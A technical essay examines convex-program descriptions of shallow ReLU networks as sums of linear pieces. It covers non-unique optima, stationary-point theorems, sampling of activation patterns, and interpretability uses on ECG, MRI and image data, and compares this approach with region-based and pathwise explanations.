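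Near-ties are a problem in their own right. Suppose we move the point (0, 1) slightly towards (1, 0), to about (0.1, 0.995). As β tends to zero, the tie breaks and the only optimal network is approximately

(x_1 + 0.90x_2)+ + (−x_1 − x_2)+

If we move the point the other way, to (−0.1, 0.995), the only optimal network is

(−x_1 + 0.90x_2)+ + (x_1 − x_2)+

Each description is now unique, but the prediction at (1, 1) is 1.90 in one case and 0 in the other. A small measurement error in one training point therefore determines which points share a linear model, and proving the conjecture would not remove this instability. The rejected pairing is nearly as good. For the point (0.1, 0.995), the best network that uses it has a total length of 2.90, compared with 2.76 at the optimum. With a shift of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the difference is half a percent.

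The number of neurons also affects which optimal networks are possible. On the original four points, a network with two or three neurons can represent f or g but no mixture of them, and it cannot move gradually from one to the other without raising the training total. A network with four neurons can do both. Kim and colleagues prove a general version. Let m* be the smallest number of pieces in any optimal solution and M* the largest number in a minimal one. Once the width reaches m* + M* or n + 1, whichever is smaller, a continuous path of optimal networks connects any two optimal networks. In the four-point example, m* and M* are both 2, which gives a width of four.

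### Jumps as the penalty changes

People usually choose β by trying several values, so it helps if a small change in β changes the description only slightly. Mishkin and Pilanci prove that this is true over any range of β in which the solution is unique, but it can fail outside such a range.

One failure occurs when the network has too few neurons for the convex program to apply. The paper's example has one feature, no bias, one neuron and two training points: x = −100 with label 1, and x = 1 with label 10. The neuron can be on at only one of these points. When the weight penalty β is small, the neuron is on at x = 1, because the label there is larger. But producing the same output takes much larger weights at x = 1 than at x = −100, so as β increases, the neuron eventually switches to x = −100.

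The switch happens at β ≈ 9.09. The paper gives about 9.9 because of an arithmetic slip, which doesn't affect the argument. Just below this switch, the neuron predicts 0.91 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −100. Just above it, the two predictions are swapped. Anyone reading the network would see its only linear model move from one half of the data to the other.

With two neurons, each point can have its own. The predictions are then 10 − β and 1 − β/100. Both change smoothly with β, and the piece for x = 1 shrinks gradually until it disappears at β = 10.

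A wide network can still behave discontinuously at β = 0, where the penalty disappears. The function |x_1| + |x_2| fits the four points exactly, so it is optimal when β = 0. But its pieces have a total length of 4, compared with 2.83 for f and g, so it is not optimal for any small positive β. It equals 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), which no mixture of f and g does. A description of a network trained without weight decay can therefore be far from every description that the convex program would give.

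### Distances and volumes instead of patterns

A convex description of a network need not be built from activation patterns. Zeger and Pilanci compare several convex views of network training, in which the unknowns are output weights, probability distributions over neurons, or the network's predictions. The last view, due to Haeffele and Vidal, has a unique solution under the squared loss because all optimal networks make the same predictions on the training data. But it contains no linear models, so it removes the ambiguity without giving the kind of description the reader wanted.

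In *From Complexity to Clarity*, Pilanci (2023) derives an ordinary lasso from the training problem for a network with one feature and unpenalised biases. Each training point x_j supplies two candidate functions, (x − x_j)+ and (x_j − x)+, which measure how far an input x lies to the right or left of x_j. Fitting the lasso sets their coefficients and produces a linear spline, a chain of straight segments that bends only at training points.

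This equivalence is exact, but it promises only that at least one optimal network has this form. Take the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 with labels 0, 0, 1 and 3. As the penalty tends to zero, the network

(x − 1)+ + (x − 2)+

fits them at the lowest possible cost, and it bends at the training points 1 and 2. The network 2(x − 1.5)+ fits them at the same cost with a single piece that bends at 1.5, between the training points. At x = 1.5 the outputs are 0.5 and 0. The spline vocabulary is tidy, but here it misses the shortest description.

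With more features, Pilanci uses geometric algebra, a branch of mathematics that treats areas and volumes as objects that can be multiplied. Each neuron measures the volume of the box spanned by the input and d − 1 chosen training points, rather than the distance from one point. With two features, the box is a parallelogram with sides from the origin to the input and from the origin to one training point. If the input is on the correct side of the line through the origin and that training point, the neuron outputs the parallelogram's area divided by a measure of the training point's size. Otherwise it outputs zero.

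Whether this description is exact depends on the penalty:

| Features and penalty | Building blocks | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| any number, weight decay | linear pieces with activation patterns | exact |
| one, unpenalised biases | distances to training points | exact |
| any number, no biases, penalty on absolute weights | volumes spanned by training points and coordinate axes | exact |
| two or more, weight decay | distances to lines, planes and so on through training points | approximate |

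The penalty on absolute weights from the previous section also makes individual coefficients sparse. On the four points, the volume vocabulary produces |x_1| + |x_2|, whose pieces are each perpendicular to two of the training points. Its penalty is 4, which is optimal, but f and g also have a penalty of 4, so the description is not unique even though the equivalence is exact.

Under ordinary weight decay, the best function that the same building blocks can form on the four points is |x_1| + |x_2|, whose length is 41% above the optimum. Pilanci proves that the best such network has an objective value at most 1/(1 − ε) times the optimum, provided that any two unit weight vectors in the same activation cone are at most ε < 1 apart. The four points leave cones 90 degrees wide, where that distance can exceed 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. For random Gaussian data, the number of training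 points needed for the guarantee grows like d/ε⁴. At ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 10,000 points per feature, up to an unspecified constant.

Networks with near-optimal objective values can also give very different explanations. In the example with the shifted point, two networks differed in length by only half a percent but paired the data in opposite ways.

Pilanci suggests a method called polishing to make existing networks fit this vocabulary. It finds the training points to which a trained neuron is most nearly perpendicular, replaces the neuron with one exactly perpendicular to them, and then retrains the later weights. In tests on small image and text tasks, polishing improved accuracy, and Pilanci describes the resulting neurons as "fully interpretable as oriented distance functions". But the polished network is not the one that somebody wanted to understand. The new description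 can also be long. For full-rank data with 3,072 features, such as small colour photographs, each neuron's formula involves 3,071 training images.

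## Does the description fit networks trained by gradient descent?

Multiplying the two layers of weights together turns any shallow ReLU network, even one with random weights, into a sum of gated linear pieces. Listing a trained network's linear pieces is therefore not evidence for Pilanci and Ergen's theory.

Their theory also explains that training arrives at particular pieces because they solve a convex program. For a network at a global optimum, this follows from Theorem 1. But gradient descent can stop elsewhere, so most trained networks require a different theorem.

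### The stationary-point theorem

If gradient descent converges, it converges to a stationary point, where no small change of the weights gives a first-order improvement. For ReLU networks, the definition is Clarke's, which averages the slopes on the two sides of a kink. Wang and colleagues proved that every stationary point is a global optimum of a smaller convex program, which they call subsampled because it contains only the activation patterns of the network's own neurons. Ergen and Pilanci extend this result to other piecewise linear neurons in Theorem 2.2 of their 2023 paper.

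The proof is short for a neuron that has no training point exactly on its border. Let s be the sum of the training inputs at which the neuron is on, each multiplied by its residual (the label minus the prediction). At a stationary point, the neuron's weights satisfy

βu = αs and βα = u·s

Taking the dot product of the first equation with u gives β‖u‖² = α(u·s) = βα², so the inner and outer weights have the same length. It follows that s has length β and points along u, or in the opposite direction if α is negative. This is the optimality condition for a nonzero piece in the convex program. Since the program is convex, no other pieces with the same patterns could do better.

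A small example shows how much this explains. Take the training points (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and let β = 0.1. The network has two neurons with starting weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and both outer weights are 1. One neuron is on only at (1, 0) and the other only at (0, 1). The data have no effect on the negative weights, so weight decay shrinks them towards zero without ever changing their sign. With small steps, gradient descent approaches

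f(x) = 0.9(x_1)+ + 0.9(x_2)+

Training reaches a total of 0.19. The best network has a single piece, 0.93(x_1 + x_2)+, and a total of 0.136. On the training data, the two networks predict about the same value, 0.90 for the trained network and 0.93 for the best one. At the new input (1, −1), however, the trained network outputs 0.9 and the best one outputs 0.

If the convex program may use only the two patterns that the neurons had during training, its solution is (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9). The theorem therefore explains why the coefficients are 0.9. It cannot explain why the network uses a separate piece for each point when one piece would be enough for both, because the starting weights caused that separation.

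### Neurons on the border

Both neurons in this example end up on the border of their cones, where the pattern depends on whether a neuron at its border counts as on. Ergen and Pilanci count it as on, so both final neurons are on at both points. The program with that single pattern has an optimum of 0.136 instead of 0.19.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by using patterns with three states: on, off and exactly zero. Ergen and Pilanci argue that ordinary on/off patterns are enough. But their argument shows only that the value at a border is no lower than the smaller of the values on either side, which does not make the border optimal.

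A counterexample has the inputs (1, −1) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and β = 0.1. A network with the single piece (0.9, 0) is stationary in Clarke's sense and has a total of 0.595. The piece is on at the first point and exactly at the border for the second. The program reaches 0.568 if we count the second point as off and about 0.21 if we count it as on, so the network is not optimal for either pattern. Gradient descent is unlikely to stop there, since the total decreases on both sides of the border, but the three-state version is safer to rely on.

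### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the patterns as given. Ergen and Pilanci describe gradient descent as a local "active set" solver, which works with a few of the convex program's variables at a time. Patterns enter and leave this set as neurons cross borders. This description is helpful but doesn't predict which patterns will be in the set at the end. Wang and colleagues show that the network's distance from the global optimum is exactly the gap between the subsampled program and the full one, so it depends entirely on the patterns.

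Early stopping is another difficulty. According to the ICLR Blogposts explainer, people often stop training before the network reaches a local minimum. The equations above show that, with very small steps, the difference ‖u‖² − α² shrinks at a rate of 2β, however quickly the network fits the labels. At β = 0.001 and a step size of 0.01, the difference takes about 35,000 steps to halve, so a network can fit its training data long before its weights have the balance the theorem requires.

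Without weight decay, the difference never shrinks. The convex program then has no penalty that favors one of the many exact fits over the others, so it cannot be used to explain why training produced a particular one.

Small batches cause a milder problem, because stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Wang and colleagues cite results that SGD's limit points are almost surely stationary, but with a fixed step size the noise usually keeps the weights moving. Ergen and Pilanci write that such methods converge to a neighbourhood of a stationary point. The description is then approximate, and nobody has bounded how far the pieces can be from the program's solution.

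### How often does training reach the convex optimum?

Wang and colleagues used gradient descent to train a five-neuron network twice on their three-point example with labels 1, 0 and 0. Both times, all the nonzero neurons lay along the single optimal piece, (0.86, −0.79), so the network was a split version of the convex solution. This is direct evidence that training can find the right pieces, although on a tiny problem.

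Ergen and Pilanci's test with five points is less favourable to gradient descent. The inputs are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the labels are 1, −1, 1, 1 and −1, and each neuron has a bias. With β set to 0.001, they trained networks with 8, 15 and 50 neurons by SGD, from ten random starts each. SGD often got stuck above the convex optimum when the network had few neurons, but more runs reached it as the width increased.

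The 8-neuron networks were wide enough to represent an optimal solution, since five points never need more than six neurons. At 12 neurons or more, Wang and colleagues' results guarantee a path from any starting weights to a global optimum along which the total never rises. But the path can be flat in places, and gradient descent cannot follow it there.

Ergen and Pilanci also compared SGD with the convex program on 90 datasets from the public UCI repository, each with fewer than 5,000 examples. They used the squared loss with β = 0.001 and tuned SGD's step size. The gap in test performance closed as the networks became wider, but on their heart-signal data, SGD never reached the convex program's training optimum.

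The UCI comparison is broad, but it measures only predictions, not the linear pieces behind them. Ergen and Pilanci compared the weights in one experiment, on 387 images, and found almost the same filters in all five runs. However, that network was linear and had no activation patterns, so the experiment could not test whether gradient descent finds the right ones.

### Neurons change their patterns during training

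The ICLR Blogposts explainer tracks the patterns of 20 neurons as they train on 100 random points in 10 dimensions, with labels that depend linearly on the inputs. Each neuron starts with its own pattern, but after 300 steps the 20 neurons have only five distinct patterns among them.

This fits another result by Wang and colleagues, who showed that at a stationary point, neurons with the same sign and the same three-state pattern all point in the same direction. A network with five patterns therefore has at most ten distinct pieces when training reaches such a point, two for each pattern, so its description may be much shorter than its list of neurons.

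In a related run in the explainer, a convex program was built from the neurons' current patterns and solved at every training step. At the start, the network's loss was 1 and the program's optimum was 0.1. With the initial patterns fixed, the loss could not have fallen below 0.1. Gradient descent went below 0.1 at around step 175. The initial patterns were therefore poor, and much of what training achieved was to replace them.

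The size of the starting weights affects how much the patterns change. The explainer compares two networks with 1,000 neurons, both trained on four points that lie on a straight line.

| | Large starting weights | Very small starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early training | neurons hardly move | neurons turn towards a few directions while the loss stays high |
| Patterns | only a few neurons change theirs | many neurons come to share one |
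| Outcome | very low loss, with large swings between the points | fast convergence once the neurons have aligned |

For these data the convex optimum is a single neuron. The network with large starting weights fits the points closely, but its output between them is completely different from that of the optimum.

Large starting weights should suit the convex description, because if no neuron changes its pattern, we know the right subsampled program before training begins. But in the explainer's experiments, training became too slow to reach the minimum that this program describes. With very small starting weights, the neurons do form a few groups, but we can no longer tell from their starting patterns which program to solve.

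### Is the program useful if the patterns come from training?

According to the explainer, "we cannot hope that the convex problem will give us an insight", because one has to know the patterns first, and nobody can predict in general which patterns gradient descent will use or which are best.

I think this objection is right for someone who wants to forecast the result of training, and the run in which gradient descent overtook its initial patterns supports it.

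Someone who wants to understand a finished network is in a better position, because multiplying the data matrix by the neurons' weights once gives all the dot products, and their signs are the patterns. Even the explainer states that the convex problem can describe every local minimum that gradient descent finds.

But such an explanation takes as given which patients each neuron responds to. The program shows that, for this grouping, the coefficients are the best available under the penalty. It doesn't explain the grouping itself, which may matter more than the coefficients to a reader who asks why the network treats two patients differently.

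### Sampling patterns at random

The full list of patterns is usually too long, so people who solve the convex program directly often sample some of them. They draw a random vector g with normally distributed entries, record which training points x have a positive x·g, and repeat. The chance of drawing a pattern is the fraction of all directions that lie in its cone.

Ergen and Pilanci calculated how many draws are enough to find every pattern. They represent the patterns as the corners of a zonotope, the shape formed by adding up the training inputs with weights between 0 and 1. Each corner is the sum of the inputs at which some neuron is on. If the rarest pattern has probability θ, the chance of missing it in N draws is at most e^(−θN). Adding up this chance over all P patterns shows that

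N ≥ (1/θ) · log(P/ε)

draws find all of them with probability at least 1 − ε.

The inputs (2, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 0) give four patterns, and the two rarest each have probability 1/8. By this formula, finding all four with 95% probability takes 36 draws. Ergen and Pilanci's worked example uses the angle in radians, π/4, instead of the probability, which would give only six draws. With six draws, each of the two rarest patterns has a 45% chance of not appearing.

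The bound does not make large problems manageable. Since θ is at most 1/P, the number of draws is at least P log(P/ε), which is more than the number of patterns. Ergen and Pilanci therefore first replace the data with a low-rank approximation, which has fewer patterns. Under the squared loss, the resulting total is at most (1 + σ/β)² times the optimum, where σ is the largest singular value that the approximation discards. They expect this factor to be close to 1 for real data. In their synthetic test, with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is 121, although the measured totals were much closer to the optimum than that.

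A small sample of patterns can be enough for a good total even if it misses nearly all of them. In *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time*, Kim and Pilanci (2024) studied random Gaussian inputs where the number of points, n, is a fixed multiple of the number of features. They proved that the optimum of the sampled program is, with high probability, within a factor of order √(log n) of the true optimum. The number of patterns needed grows only like log n, as long as the network is also wide enough to hold an optimal solution.

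The theorem's constants are large. With 300 points and 10 features, it requires roughly 117,000 neurons for a failure parameter of 5%, whereas about 30 were enough in Kim and Pilanci's experiment of that size. Even with as many features as points, one part of the guaranteed factor is above 500 at n = 300. The theorem helps show how the error grows with the data, but its bounds are too loose to give confidence in a particular network.

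Kim and Pilanci also apply their result to gradient descent. If fewer than half of the initial patterns change during training, and which ones change is random, the remaining patterns are a random sample. The network's total is then within a factor of order √(log n) of the optimum. When they counted the changes on random data and MNIST, the assumption held.

The description fails in the explainer's run with 20 neurons. The neurons all started with different patterns and ended with only five patterns among them, so at least 15 neurons must have changed theirs. Chance also probably doesn't decide which patterns change, since neurons move in response to the data.

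### What a sampled solution shows about a trained network

Solving a program with random patterns produces a new network, and the linear pieces in the solution describe only that network. On CIFAR-10, Ergen and Pilanci's convex models reached up to 56.9% test accuracy, compared with 54.2% for ordinary training. Taking the patterns from random image filters worked much better than drawing them from a normal distribution. These results may be a reason to use convex training, but they don't show what the linear pieces of the ordinarily trained network are.

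For the image experiments, Ergen and Pilanci also replaced the cone constraints with a mild penalty. If a piece violates its cone constraint, the corresponding ReLU neuron is active at different training points from those set in the program, and its outputs differ from the program's.

A sampled solution may not be a point where gradient descent could stop. Mishkin and Pilanci state that the minimum of every subsampled program is a stationary point, but this is not true in general. The earlier inputs (1, −1) and (0, 1), now with labels 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, give a counterexample. If the program may use only the pattern "on at both points", its optimum is the piece (0.9, 0), with a total of 0.095. In the ReLU network, this neuron can turn towards (1, −1) and switch off at the second point, which lowers the total to 0.068. The cone constraint prevents this in the program, but gradient descent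 has no such constraint.

Comparing totals can still show that a better network exists. It does so when a sampled program that respects the cones has a lower optimum than the trained network's total, provided the width allows it. If the program's optimum is higher, we learn nothing, because the sample may have missed the patterns that matter.

### Checking a trained network

The stationary-point theorem suggests a test for any shallow ReLU network trained with weight decay. The first step is to compare the length of each neuron's inner weight vector with the size of its outer weight. If they differ noticeably, training has not reached a stationary point, so the theorem does not apply yet.

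The next step is to compute the dot product of each remaining neuron with each training input and record the patterns, marking values very close to zero as border cases. The convex program is then solved with only these patterns, with the dot product held at zero for the border cases. The network's total cannot be lower than the program's optimum. If the two are equal, no network with these patterns can have a lower total.

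For the two-neuron example, the comparison looks like this:

| Network | Its total | Optimum for its own patterns | Optimum for all patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped early, with pieces (0.97, −0.05) and (−0.05, 0.97) | 0.195 | 0.190 | 0.136 |
| trained to the end | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.136 |

Stopping early causes the difference between 0.195 and 0.190. The patterns cause the difference between 0.190 and 0.136, which longer training of the same kind would not remove.

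The totals can agree even when the pieces differ. To check the pieces, one can sum the network's pieces within each pattern and sign and compare the sums with the program's solution. A mismatch may be harmless, because the subsampled program can have several solutions. Mishkin and Pilanci's test for linearly independent outputs shows whether the solution is unique. The training predictions must agree in either case.

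The explainer compares the totals at each training step. Wang and colleagues compared the pieces, but only for three data points. Running both comparisons on networks of ordinary size would take fairly little work and would show how well the convex account describes them.

### Why a global optimum is harder to certify

The check above covers only the patterns the network uses. To certify a global optimum, we also have to show that adding any other pattern would not help, by running the earlier optimality test, |ρ·(Xu)+| ≤ β, in every direction u.

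One failing direction is enough to rule out optimality. In the two-neuron example, both residuals are 0.1, and the direction (1, 1)/√2 gives 0.141, which exceeds β = 0.1. But passing a thousand random directions doesn't prove optimality, because an untested direction may still fail.

Wang and colleagues give a complete procedure that lists all the patterns and checks the optimality conditions for each. Its running time is polynomial in the number of training points for data of fixed rank, but the list is too long for the procedure to be practical unless the rank is very low.

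Zeger and Pilanci describe a criterion by Haeffele and Vidal that seems to avoid the list but requires the same search. A locally optimal network is globally optimal if it remains locally optimal after we add a neuron whose weights are all zero. If the new neuron's inner weights then grow to tu and its outer weight to ±t, where u has length 1 and t is small, the error changes by about ∓t²ρ·(Xu)+ and the penalty increases by βt². The enlarged network is therefore locally optimal only if |ρ·(Xu)+| ≤ β for every direction u.

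## Does the description help a person understand the network?

The main demonstration of the convex description on real data uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's voltage over time. Ergen and Pilanci trained a network to predict each voltage from the three before it, using 2,393 examples. The network had 50 neurons, and the penalty β was 0.005. They solved the convex program with a standard solver. For comparison, they trained the network by SGD in batches of 100 examples, with several step sizes.

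In the reported experiments, the convex solution achieved a better value of the training objective and made better predictions on held-out data. Neither result measures whether anyone understands the network.

Zeger and Pilanci present the same experiment and add an interpretation. They write that a linear predictor applies the same three weights to every signal, "whether they are spiking or in a rest phase", while the network applies different linear models to different types of signal. A cardiologist might well find this helpful. But every ReLU network, including the one trained by SGD, switches between linear models, so the interpretation does not depend on the convex program. They also do not list the weights of the local models or say how many there are.

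The words "spiking" and "rest" may also mislead a reader into expecting the network to switch linear models at a certain voltage. As Ergen and Pilanci describe them, the inputs are three voltages with no constant feature, so multiplying all three by ten doesn't change which neurons are on. The readings (0.1, 0.2, 0.4) and (1, 2, 4) get the same linear model, even if the first is a small wobble at rest and the second is the start of a spike. The network can still treat most spikes differently from most of the rest phase, because they differ in shape as well as height.

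Zeger and Pilanci's other time-series experiment also measures only prediction error. It forecasts trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from three quantities over the previous five time steps. The convex solver gave the same low validation error whatever the starting point, while the results of SGD and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, varied over five random starts. Repeatable training helps anyone who has to explain a model, but two networks with the same error can still have different linear pieces.

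### Matching image patches to filters

In *Convex Regularization Behind Neural Reconstruction*, Sahiner, Mardani and colleagues (2020) looked more closely at what the linear pieces do in networks that remove noise from images. Each network moves a small window across the image and predicts the clean value of the central pixel from the noisy values inside the window. With a window of 3 × 3 pixels, each training example is a patch with nine features. Their 600 training images of handwritten digits, each 28 × 28 pixels, supply 470,400 such patches.

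Here a linear piece is an image filter, which multiplies the nine pixels in a patch by nine weights and adds up the results. Engineers already know how to read filters. For example, nine equal weights blur an image, and weights of opposite sign on the left and right respond to vertical edges. Sahiner and colleagues describe the network as selecting the filters that are on for a patch, then adding up their outputs.

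An ordinary network with 512 filters and a convex program with 8,000 randomly sampled activation patterns reached the same loss in training. A plot of the frequency responses of 600 of the filters shows how strongly each one passes smooth areas and fine detail. Some of the filters were essentially zero.

Next, they recorded a long string of zeros and ones for each output pixel, showing which patterns with nonzero filters were on. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort these strings into 12 groups. Marking each pixel with its group produces a map of the digit that shows which parts the network processes similarly.

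Such a map gives a reader a picture, which a table of weights does not. But Sahiner and colleagues chose the number of groups, and k-means would have returned 12 even if the network did not treat patches in 12 distinct ways. Pixels in the same group have similar but not necessarily identical strings, so a single filter may not describe the whole group exactly.

The convex model is also larger than the network it is meant to explain. With two filters per pattern and nine weights per filter, 8,000 patterns require 144,000 weights, while the ordinary network has 5,120. Sparsity removes some of these, but Sahiner and colleagues do not say how many filters remain. An easier task needs far fewer patterns. To match the ordinary network, the convex program needed about 4,000 patterns when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, but only 125 when the standard deviation was 0.1.

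Sahiner and colleagues also applied the method to magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They trained on 1,741 knee images from 49 patients and tested on 370 from 10 patients. Each window was 7 × 7 pixels. The convex and ordinary networks again reached the same loss.

Sahiner and colleagues chose medical imaging because a reconstruction network can react to a small disturbance with artifacts that hide real anatomy. In the linear description, the sum of the active filters gives the exact contribution of each of the 49 nearby input pixels to an output pixel. It also predicts how the output will respond to a small disturbance, as long as no neuron switches on or off. An engineer could use this to trace a suspicious bright spot back to the input. The researchers did not test this use, and they left a fuller evaluation on images of diseased tissue to future work.

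### Is a linear piece just a neuron under another name?

A sceptic could object that the convex description only relabels the network, since each piece is a neuron with its two layers of weights multiplied together. There are as many pieces as distinct neurons, so if the original weights were hard to understand, the new description will be too.

This is true of the list itself, but the convex program also provides information that the weights alone do not contain, starting with a test of whether a solution is optimal. Ergen and Pilanci point out that there is no other known systematic way to check this for the original training problem.

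Suppose that we have only the two-neuron network from the previous section, with its total of 0.190, and do not know the best one. It failed the test by a factor of √2 (0.141 against a limit of 0.1). If we divide its residuals by √2, they satisfy the constraint in Pilanci and Ergen's dual problem and give a lower bound. Both labels are 1 and both residuals are 0.1, so the bound is

½‖y‖² − ½‖y − q‖² = 1 − 0.929² ≈ 0.136, where q = (0.071, 0.071)

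No network can have a total below 0.136, so this one is at most 0.054 above the optimum. The direction that fails the test, (1, 1)/√2, also shows that the network lacks a neuron that is on at both points. A reader now knows that the network treats the two points separately only because of how training happened to go.

The program also describes the alternatives. Take the four points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), all labelled 1, where many networks tie as β tends to zero. At the input (2, 1), their effective linear models are

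(1, 2a − 1), where a can be any number from 0 to 1

In every optimal network, raising x_1 slightly therefore raises the output by the same amount, while the effect of x_2 can be anything from −1 to 1. If someone trained one of these networks and listed its pieces, the two coefficients would look equally reliable. Comparing all the optimal networks shows that the data and the penalty determine only the coefficient of x_1.

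Finally, a person can use the program to see why a piece is absent. In the three-point example with labels 4, 6 and −1, the negative piece is missing at β = 0.8 because the tested quantity reaches only 0.71 in its direction, so adding the piece would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. A negative piece would appear only if the third label fell from −1 to below about −1.13.

That last statement explains a decision in terms of the training data, which is often what people want when they dispute one. In *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026) search for influential labels in ordinary networks with a heuristic that relies partly on similar activation patterns, then retrain the network to check each set of label changes.

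So the objection holds for the pieces but not for the theorem, which adds information about why training favours certain pieces over others. This information applies fully only to networks at or near the optimum, which gradient descent may not reach, and it does not make the network's calculation any easier to follow.

### Reading the network region by region

An older way to turn a ReLU network into linear models is to divide the input space into regions along the neurons' boundaries. Inside each region, the network is a single linear function. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (Chu, Hu et al., 2018) uses this in a method called OpenBox. For a given input, OpenBox finds which neurons are on, multiplies out their weights to get the linear model, and lists the inequalities that define the region. Two inputs in the same region always get the same explanation.

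The difficulty is the number of regions. For a shallow network without biases, the maximum comes from the earlier formula for activation patterns, with neurons in place of training points. For 50 neurons and three features, it gives

2 × [C(49, 0) + C(49, 1) + C(49, 2)] = 2 × (1 + 49 + 1,176) = 2,452

| Linear pieces, three features | Most regions without biases | Most regions with biases |
|---|---|---|
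| 5 | 22 | 26 |
| 10 | 92 | 176 |
| 20 | 382 | 1,351 |
| 50 | 2,452 | 20,876 |

A 50-neuron ECG network could have more regions than the dataset has examples. Listing every region would take up to 7,356 coefficients, while listing the 50 pieces takes 150.

The pieces also show how the regions relate to each other. Crossing one boundary in a shallow network switches one neuron on or off, so the effective model changes by exactly one piece. The 50 pieces therefore describe the differences between neighbouring models much more compactly than a catalogue of regions would.

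A reader who cares about one prediction may not need the whole catalogue. Gaines and Bi (2026) proved in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights and any width and depth, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs. With three inputs, the average is at most six. The theorem assumes that the boundaries do not all meet at one point, as they do in a network without biases. For three inputs and 50 neurons without biases, a direct count gives an average of just under four. To find the neighbours, one solves a small optimisation problem for each neuron to check whether its boundary touches the region.

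A person can therefore study the regions around one input even when the network has too many regions to study as a whole. Gaines and Bi counted 2,517 regions for a network with four inputs and one hidden layer of 16 neurons. With two such layers the average was about 42,000, and with four it was about 624,000. For a network with 128 neurons trained on California house prices, they stopped the search after eight million regions. They also found that regions containing training data, where a local description matters most, tend to have more neighbours than average, which makes that description more complicated.

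For a single prediction, the effective linear model is better because it gives the network's exact local behaviour in one step. For an overview, the pieces are better if there are few of them. A person working out the output of a 50-piece ECG network by hand would need 150 multiplications just to find which pieces are on, so the network is hardly simulatable in Lipton's sense. With three pieces, the same step would take nine multiplications.

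### Leaving out the neurons that disagree

Overlapping pieces can work against each other. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, give a small example with two inputs. Near the input (1, 4), the network's output is the sum of two paths through the network and a constant:

(−x_1 + x_2) + (−x_1 − x_2 + 4) + 1 = −2x_1 + 5

The input x_2 counts in favour of the positive class on the first path and against it on the second, so it cancels out in the sum. Lim and colleagues say that the combined model "conveys mixed messages" and prefer to explain the positive prediction by the first path alone.

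The shorter explanation is easier to read but less faithful to the network. At (1, 4), the first path and the constant give 4, while the network outputs 3. The first path also suggests that a small increase in x_2 would raise the output, but it would have no effect.

The pieces of an optimal convex solution can cancel in the same way. In the earlier example where the network returns the larger of two features, the pieces (½, ½) and (½, −½) are both active at (2, 1). A person who read them one at a time would conclude that x_2 matters there, but it doesn't, because the pieces sum to (1, 0). Weight decay discourages cancellation by penalizing both pieces, but the optimal solution here still contains both.

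Lim and colleagues tested their method on VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, using photographs from ten classes. Their algorithm works backwards from the output and keeps the neurons that contribute most to the chosen class. They compared explanations with two automatic tests. "Insertion" adds pixels to an image in order of their supposed importance and rewards a fast rise in the network's score for the class. "Deletion" removes pixels in the same order and rewards a fast drop, so lower values are better.

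| Explanation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| weights of the region's exact linear model | 0.822 | 0.255 |
| the same weights multiplied by the input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| selected paths | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The selected paths had the best insertion score of the seven methods compared and the third-best deletion score. The exact linear model did considerably worse, probably because adding or removing many pixels takes the image out of the region where that model is exact. Explanations that hold over a wider range of inputs therefore do better on these tests, which give little information about small changes.

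An example from Lim and colleagues suggests how an explanation could help someone foresee mistakes. The network classified a photograph of a mantis as a prison, and the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars. If this explanation is right, the network should make similar errors on other photographs with striped backgrounds. Lim and colleagues did not check whether people can make such predictions.

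### Merging regions into regimes

In *REALM*, Cheng, Na and Li (2026) instead merge many small regions into a few large ones, which they call regimes. They first train a wide network with a single hidden layer to imitate a deeper one. They then cluster the wide network's on/off patterns and fit a sparse linear model to the data in each cluster. A separate linear classifier, the "explanatory gate", learns to predict the cluster from the input features, so a reader can see why an input belongs to a regime.

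Unlike a ReLU network, REALM is a true mixture of experts, and usually one linear model gets nearly all the weight. The phrase "a linear model for each part of the data" fits REALM far better than it fits a ReLU network. But REALM is a new model that only approximates the original network, so an explanation of REALM's prediction may not correctly explain the original network's prediction.

Cheng and colleagues tested it on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. On the tabular data, it predicted better than the other interpretable models in the comparison but worse than an ordinary neural network. On handwritten digits, it nearly matched the deep network it imitated.

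The number of regimes varied widely between datasets. California house prices required the most, 150, and the explanatory gate was less accurate at predicting the regime on this dataset. With eight features, 150 linear models have 1,200 weights, before counting the gate. More regimes can also make the explanation less stable. In an idealised version of the method, Cheng and colleagues bound the chance that random noise moves an input to another regime. The bound is informative only if the input is far enough from the nearest boundary, and this minimum distance is about 1.9 times as large with 150 regimes as with 5.

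For images, Cheng and colleagues report that the regimes are "human-readable". In one regime the digit 1 is strongly slanted, and in another it is thin and upright. Photographs of dogs separate largely by pose. These are the researchers' own descriptions of the groups. The linear models are harder to read, because they act on features the network has learned instead of pixels. One coefficient of 0.67, for example, belongs to a feature named g_613.

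### Are linear models easy to read?

All these methods assume that a person can understand a linear model once it is isolated. This is reasonable for a 3 × 3 image filter but not for a model with thousands of nonzero weights. Even three weights can mislead if the features are correlated.

Consecutive ECG readings are a good example, because they are often nearly equal. Suppose that the last three readings were all 1 and the next one is also 1. Many linear models predict this correctly:

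| Weights, latest reading first | Interpretation | Length | Prediction after readings 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | repeat the last reading | 1 | 3 |
| (2, −1, 0) | continue the line through the last two | 2.24 | 4 |
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | average the last three | 0.58 | 2 |

If the training data contain only flat stretches, all three models fit equally well, and training with weight decay produces the average because its weight vector is the shortest. This result comes from the penalty, though a reader might take it as evidence that averaging describes the heart signal well. The three models give different predictions as soon as the signal rises.

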